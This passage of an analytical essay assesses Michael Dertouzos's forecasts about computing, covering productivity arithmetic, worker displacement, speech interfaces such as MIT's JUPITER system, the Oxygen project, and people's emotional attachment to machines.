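Tripling office productivity and freeing two-thirds of all working time are different forecasts, because not everyone works in an office. In *Ancient Humans in the Information Age*, Dertouzos put office and knowledge workers at more than half of the work force. If office work takes half of all working hours and its productivity triples, the economy can produce the same output in two-thirds of the time. That would free one-third of working time, half of what he promised in the book.

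He also did not show how a gain of 200 to 1 on single tasks would add up to a threefold gain overall. The rest of the job still takes as long as it did before. If computers make a fifth of someone's job 200 times faster, the whole job takes 0.8 + 0.2/200 = 0.801 of the original time, so output per hour rises by about 25 percent. Even if the computers did their fifth instantly, the gain would be no more than 25 percent. To triple output, the job has to take a third of the original time, which at 200 to 1 means automating about 67 percent of it.

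That would be hard to achieve with electronic bulldozers, which Dertouzos expected to automate mainly "simple clerical tasks". Agents that can do whole projects could achieve more. In the freelance example above, an agent with a success rate of 41.3 percent raises output per hour by about 46 percent. Tripling output per hour would require a success rate of about 77 percent.

National figures show no gain that large. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range for the past two years. At that rate, productivity would take about 53 years to triple. Dertouzos pictured productivity already soaring in 2020, which was much too early.

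The 1998 forecast could still come true, mostly because it was more modest than it sounded. If "well into the 21st century" means 2060, tripling requires growth of only 1.8 percent a year. Dertouzos wrote that the last 80 years of the Industrial Revolution had produced the same gain. But the official figure covers all nonfarm businesses and every cause of growth, so it can't show how much of any gain in office work comes from computers.

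### Displaced workers and "info royalty"

A threefold rise in productivity could give everyone more free time, or it could leave some people with no work. Dertouzos wrote much more about the free time. He acknowledged in *Finishing the Unfinished Revolution* that factory automation had displaced jobs and that the same would happen again. But he thought people had already raised nearly all the arguments against computers during the Industrial Revolution, and he answered them by asking whether his readers wished that revolution had never happened. He said almost nobody in the industrial world had chosen to live in a cave instead.

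This is a good argument that industrialization was worthwhile in the long run, but it doesn't help the people who lose their jobs along the way. English handloom weavers lost most of their income to power looms in the early nineteenth century, and many did not live to see the benefits. In a mostly admiring strategy+business review of the 1997 book *What Will Be*, Barbara Presley Noble noted that Dertouzos knew revolutions have losers. She wanted to know whether the widening gap between rich and poor was inevitable and how technology might narrow it.

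Dertouzos's most hopeful idea was that computers would create a class of "info royalty". Rich people have servants, good information and things made to their taste. Automated procedures would give everyone else something similar, and the rise in productivity would let them work less if they chose to. He admitted that they might choose to work harder and get richer, as people had done after the Industrial Revolution. He did not explain why workers, rather than their employers, would get to choose. An employer who buys software that does two-thirds of each employee's job can dismiss two out of every three employees and keep the same output.

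Dertouzos had thought about a world without work but did not expect to see one. In March 1996, according to MIT News' *MIT Technologist Focuses Sociologist's Light on Electronic Community*, he said that in two, three or four centuries robots might produce everything people need. This would require "100% property ownership", by which he seems to have meant that everyone would have to own a share of the wealth. "Not a chance in the 21st century," he added. Teuthorn (1998), in *What will be*, nevertheless complained that the later chapters of Dertouzos's 1997 book replaced detailed scenarios with vague visions of a work-free society. She found him stronger on daily life than on society as a whole.

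Dertouzos was more worried about inequality. According to Elon University, he told the Boston Globe in 1992 that computing technologies were already widening the gap between rich and poor, both within and between countries. By 1996 he was warning that the poor would revolt if nobody helped them. In *The Rich People's Computer?* (MIT Technology Review, 1999), he reported that Bangladesh devoted 0.1 percent of its economy to information technology and the United States 10 percent. Since the average American was also 30 times richer, the United States spent about 3,000 times as much per person.

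Dertouzos wanted governments and donors to pay for education and infrastructure in poor countries, whose people could then sell office work over the Internet. His attempt to plan this for Nepal failed because only 27 percent of the population could read, and few of those knew English. In *BOOK*, the mailing-list reviewer Brian Williams (2001) thought Dertouzos's last book was weak on social policy. He complained that Dertouzos listed cultural taboos and the misuse of resources among the causes of poverty but then proposed aid that would address neither. Other reviewers were kinder, including Greenberger (2001), who called the book persuasive in *Toward the Invisible Computer*, though he had known Dertouzos for nearly forty years.

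Williams missed a worse problem with the plan. In the world Dertouzos imagined for 2020, India had doubled its economy, mostly by selling clerical office work and software services. But he also expected computers to be doing the simple clerical work by then. If they did that work in New York, companies there would have much less of it to send to Bangalore.

Dertouzos was therefore only partly an advocate of augmenting people rather than replacing them. He wanted people to give the orders and be able to overrule the machine, and he expected them to shape their own software. But he measured success by how much human work disappeared, and he never proposed keeping a task for a person that a computer could do just as well. In *Ancient Humans in the Information Age*, he treated office workers and computers as two ways of producing the same thing, one paid for with wages and the other with capital.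 The Athens program helps the traveler but takes business from the travel agent. In the 1998 column, he wrote that when bulldozers arrived, the workers threw away their shovels and moved more earth with their fingertips, but he did not mention that a building site needs far fewer drivers than it needed shovelers.

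## Speech, the Oxygen project and the limits of extending human abilities

Dertouzos wanted people to give computers orders by talking. He explained why in *Speech and Vision*, a 2000 column in MIT Technology Review. He thought a machine was easy to use if people could deal with it in ways they already knew, chiefly speech and vision. In his view, having few controls or few capabilities didn't make a machine simple. People get lost in a watch that has one button for changing modes and another for choosing functions. A car that could only go forward and turn right could get anywhere, but nobody would prefer it to their own.

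Dertouzos concluded that people and machines should converse in speech, and that machines should use large displays for whatever they have to show. People use speech equally for sending and receiving ideas. Although vision occupies two-thirds of the human cerebral cortex by his figure, people take in far more through their eyes than they can express with gestures. Visual communication would be more balanced, he wrote, "if we all sported display monitors on our chests". In Athens he could hold a conversation through a car window by turning his wrist and pulling faces, but people who can talk nearly always do. He made an exception for lessons in skiing or juggling, and he wanted machine vision, as it improved, to support speech.

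Dertouzos was right about displays, but in arguing for speech he compared it only with gestures. People can also communicate ideas by typing, which most computer users already know how to do. Two years earlier, he had written in MIT Technology Review that he would throw away all the fancy hardware for a keyboard and printer that understood him as well as his assistant did. This suggests that understanding mattered more to him than speech, and the success of chatbots, which many people use by typing, supports that earlier view.

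Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought speech had a more basic problem. In *The Limits of Speech Recognition* (2000), he argued that speaking uses the same working memory that people need for solving problems, while moving a hand mostly leaves it free. In a 1993 experiment, he and his students had 16 people give a word processor spoken commands. Speech made most tasks 12 to 30 percent faster because users could keep their hands on the keyboard. But for one task, they had to memorize mathematical symbols, move down a page and type the symbols from memory. People who said "page down" had more trouble than mouse users and kept scrolling back to look at the symbols again.

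The experiment was small, and speech did better on most of the tasks. The objection is strongest for writing and editing, where people have to keep a thought in mind while they talk. It hardly applies to a request like "Take me to Athens next weekend", because the speaker has finished thinking and has nothing left to remember. Dertouzos went too far in recommending speech across the whole range of human interests, but speech suited the chores he most wanted to hand over.

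### How a spoken question became an answer

Victor Zue's group at LCS had a system called JUPITER that told callers the weather in more than 500 cities. It opened to the public in May 1997 and received over 30,000 calls in two years. *JUPITER* (Zue, Seneff and colleagues, 2000) explains how the system worked.

Suppose a caller asked JUPITER, "Will it rain tomorrow in Boston?" The speech recognizer compared the sounds with the pronunciations of the 1,957 words in its vocabulary, nearly half of which concerned geography. It produced a network of possible sentences, scored by how well they matched the sounds and how likely their words were to follow one another. A second program used a grammar the researchers had written by hand to choose the most promising sentence and identify the topic as rain, the date as tomorrow and the city as Boston. JUPITER then turned this into a database query. It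 had already analyzed the day's weather reports in the same way, so it could pick out the parts about rain, which it put into English and read aloud with a speech synthesizer.

JUPITER's narrow context made speech much easier to interpret. Zue (1997) pointed out in *Conversational Interfaces* that "euthanasia" and "youth in Asia" sound alike, but a weather system can ignore the first. Right after listing the Californian cities it knew, JUPITER favored interpretations that included one of them.

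Every new subject needed its own vocabulary, grammar and recordings. JUPITER got about 10 percent of words wrong in the laboratory. That figure more than tripled in the first week of public calls and fell only as the researchers collected more calls.

### Dertouzos's 90 percent

In the 1998 column, Dertouzos wrote that the laboratory's systems understood "some 90 percent" of the queries that normal people put to them. Zue and colleagues reported a lower figure for JUPITER, which they tested on 2,238 recordings of callers' speech. JUPITER answered 1,755 whose meaning the researchers could check automatically, and it understood 78.8 percent of those. It refused to answer another 105, and the researchers could not automatically check the remaining 378. JUPITER therefore understood at least 62 percent of all the recordings.

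ISIP's *Speech Recognition/Understanding Demos* similarly lists 80 percent for inexperienced users of a version with a smaller vocabulary. Dertouzos's figure is closer to the result of a 1995 government-run test of air-travel systems, in which the best system misunderstood 8.9 percent of spoken queries. But Zue noted that this result counted only queries the database could answer.

Dertouzos played down the errors because users could notice them and ask again, as they would with a person. If every attempt had an independent 79 percent chance of success, two attempts would be enough about 96 percent of the time. But JUPITER's failures tended to cluster. It accepted 80 percent of utterances that followed one it had rightly accepted, but only 56 percent of those that followed one it had rightly rejected. It also made more than twice as many word errors with strongly accented speakers as with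 men in general. Some callers probably failed repeatedly while others had little trouble.

Dertouzos expected systems like these to be commercially viable in five to seven years, by 2003 to 2005. He was, if anything, too cautious about telephone services, since Harrison (1996), in *Ask, and Ye Shall Compute*, reported that a former member of Zue's project had already co-founded a company to sell its technology. But most early commercial systems were more rigid than JUPITER and made callers answer a fixed series of questions.

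Assistants that covered many subjects took longer. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014. Siri was still "much-maligned" when Apple unveiled a rebuilt version in June 2026 (Bhutani, 2026, *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*). The new Siri uses models based on Google's Gemini (Bhatia, 2026, *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*). Even so, Singh (2026), in *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, found it more useful in daily life than Google's assistant because it worked better with other companies' apps. This is one reviewer's experience, but it fits Dertouzos's view that the point of talking to a computer was to get it to do something.

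Zue's group planned to widen the conversation by combining narrow subjects. Zue told the New York Times that he did not know how to build HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The assistants of 2026 use an approach that was impossible at LCS in 1998. They start from a general language model and connect it to particular services, which avoids writing a new grammar for every subject.

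### Oxygen

In the Oxygen project, Dertouzos tried to combine speech with the rest of human-centered computing. He described its eight technologies in Scientific American's *The Future of Computing (circa 1999)* (1999). The Handy 21 was a handheld device with a display, a camera and a radio that software could turn into a cellphone, a two-way radio or an FM receiver. The Enviro 21 was a more powerful version for walls and car trunks, where it could control heating and appliances. A network called Net 21 connected them. The other five were those in his plan for human-centered computing. A user would be able to say, "Get me the big red document that came a month ago."

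Sources give different dates for the start of Oxygen because they refer to different events. According to MIT News' *Alliance to develop human-centered computers* (2000), LCS announced the project in April 1999 and launched it that fall with seed money from DARPA. Laser Focus World's *The road to human-centered computing* (2001) gives September 1999, which fits the fall launch. Weisman's *Oxygen burst* (2004) gives June 2000, about when the companies that helped fund the project formed the Oxygen Alliance.

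The funding also changed. *Project Aims to Unhitch Computing From PC Harness* (Markoff, 1999) described a five-year, $40 million project financed by DARPA. By 2000 the planned total was $50 million, and Computerworld reported that six companies, including Hewlett-Packard and Nokia, would provide more than half of it and DARPA the rest. In 2004 Weisman put the companies' share at $30 million and DARPA's seed money at about $3 million. Unless DARPA contributed more later, the project fell well short of $50 million, and industry paid for nearly all of it.

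LCS contributed Zue's speech systems and Raw, a processor that software could reconfigure for different tasks, designed by Anant Agarwal's group. The AI Lab contributed computer vision, software for rooms that respond to the people in them, and START, a program that answered factual questions such as the population of Poland. Rodney Brooks, the AI Lab's director, told gihyo.jp's *People-centric Computing* that he had not touched his office light switch for over six months, because he could tell the room to turn on the lights.

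Brooks also explained that vision helped with speech by locating the person who was talking. Once cameras had found the speaker, the computer aimed a set of ceiling microphones at that spot without moving them. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, so the computer delayed the signals by different amounts before adding them together. This aligned the speaker's voice across the signals and made it stronger relative to noise from elsewhere in the room. Dertouzos had proposed this supporting role for machine vision.

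The researchers had less success in combining the parts into one system. At a demonstration in June 2004, nearly three years after Dertouzos died, they showed the Raw chip, a wall of 1,020 microphones that could pick out one voice at a party, talking information kiosks, and indoor beacons called Crickets. A Cricket sends radio and ultrasound signals together, and a receiver uses the gap between their arrivals to calculate its distance from the beacon, much as people use the delay between lightning and thunder to judge how far away a storm is. A start-up was making Crickets, and Hewlett-Packard had used the project's audio compression in its pocket computers.

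Weisman reported that the operating system meant to connect Oxygen's inventions was "still on the drawing board". The researchers had also put machine-to-machine interaction on hold, although Dertouzos had expected much of the productivity gain to come from it. Oxygen produced several good components but not the system he had described. Still, the Handy 21 was a good forecast of the smartphone, which became a mass product within a few years of the project's end.

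### Brooks and the machine with a face

Brooks agreed with Dertouzos that people had spent too long adapting to computers. He told gihyo.jp that "we should bring the computer out into our world". Dertouzos had made the same point in Scientific American, observing that during the Industrial Revolution motors came to people inside refrigerators and cars, rather than people going to "motorspace".

Dertouzos and Brooks disagreed about what future computers should be like. Both spoke at an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference in San Jose, held in March 2001 according to eWEEK's *Robo Cop-Out* (2001). According to *Humans and Machines Converge at ACM1* (2001), Dertouzos said the revolution would be finished when the computer vanished beneath the services it provided. Brooks wanted robots to send and receive emotional signals, and thought a human shape would make them easier to deal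 with. He showed a video of Kismet, an MIT robot with a simple face that could express moods and recognize some human emotions. He also expected people to become partly mechanical, with artificial limbs and retinal implants.

Dertouzos had the better idea for most of what people ask computers to do, since giving a computer a face doesn't help anyone book a flight. Brooks was more aware of how people might feel about a machine that responded to them. He reported that people in his laboratory felt sad when somebody switched Kismet off.

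Brooks was as cautious as Dertouzos about what machines could understand. Oxygen's cameras could recognize a face or detect where someone was pointing, but Brooks said the project was not trying to distinguish a glass of water from a cellphone or a screwdriver. Almost twenty years earlier, Dertouzos had used a vase to show why machine vision was hard, and his own project still avoided the problem.

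### Reason, action, feeling and faith

At the end of his last book, Dertouzos asked whether any of this would make people more fully human. In the passage reprinted as *Finishing the Unfinished Revolution*, he divided being human into reason, action, feeling and faith, and judged what computers could add to each.

Dertouzos expected reason to benefit greatly, through better access to information and better communication. Action would benefit because machines could control physical things and act on their owners' behalf. He thought computers could do only a little for feeling. They could bring people more art, and a film that arrived over the Internet could still make them cry, but it would not make them feel more deeply. He claimed that a spectacular 3-D video of a plane crash would produce no more sincere sympathy for the victims than a good newspaper article. He thought computers could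 do nothing for faith, which he considered internal to a person and beyond the reach of information.

Dertouzos's verdict on faith follows mostly from his definition. Printing also conveys only information, but cheap printed Bibles changed how millions of people practiced their religion, and very likely at least some of them gained faith from reading one. His verdict on reason was too generous, since having more information doesn't necessarily make people think better. He had relied on that distinction when he told Kurzweil that word processors had not improved on Socrates.

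Dertouzos also worried that technology would strengthen reason at the expense of feeling and faith. He wanted schools and universities to stop separating technology from the humanities, because decisions about illness, families or genetic engineering involve reason, feeling and faith. This is good advice even if he was wrong about what computers can add to each part of life.

### The forces of the cave

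Dertouzos thought computers would not be able to convey at all what he called the forces of the cave, the primitive emotions people feel when they face a predator, protect a child or trust a member of their tribe. He said teams working over the Internet did well if their members already knew one another, but became less effective when new people joined, until everyone had met, shaken hands and drunk beer together. He said British Petroleum's teams had found this when troubleshooting remote oil wells. When MIT planned its own distance courses, it decided that remote students would need to spend nearly as much time on campus as away from it.

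His other example was a father who grabs his 14-year-old son by the collar and tells him never to do something again. The boy feels a primitive fear because, whatever he knows about his father, he instinctively senses that the situation could get worse. Dertouzos argued that even a perfect simulation of the father's face, voice and grip from 3,000 miles away would not produce this fear, because the boy would know he could switch it off.

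The example shows only that a distant father can't hurt his son during the call. He could still punish him when he got home, and the boy can't prevent that by ending the call. A threatening phone call can terrify people who believe the caller knows where they live. They fear what the caller might do, even though the caller isn't in the room.

The evidence about teams is better, but it doesn't separate distance from unfamiliarity. New members also slow down a team that shares an office, because they have to learn the work and their colleagues have to learn what they are good at. To show that distance was the problem, Dertouzos needed to compare teams that met in person with teams that spent as much time getting to know one another online. In the same passage, he wrote that a Greek and a Turk who both loved early music could get to know each other on the Internet, and that such casual talk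 made people less likely to kill each other. That would be surprising if people could not build any trust at a distance.

Dertouzos was probably right that meeting in person helps people trust each other, and wrong to treat it as a requirement. Strangers now rent rooms in one another's homes after exchanging a few messages. This trust is weaker than trust between friends because it relies partly on reviews, payment systems and the law, but it is often enough.

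Dertouzos was writing about people who use computers to reach one another, so machines themselves are a separate case. Shneiderman argued in 2000 that designers could not build trusted friendship into a machine, because friends depend on shared histories and the experience of having a body. That may be true of friendship in the full sense, but people can become attached without it. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and after protests the company restored it for paying customers. Neither this episode nor the story about Kismet shows how common such attachment is. But both count against Dertouzos's idea that an off switch keeps strong emotions away, because in both cases people were upset that someone had turned the system off.
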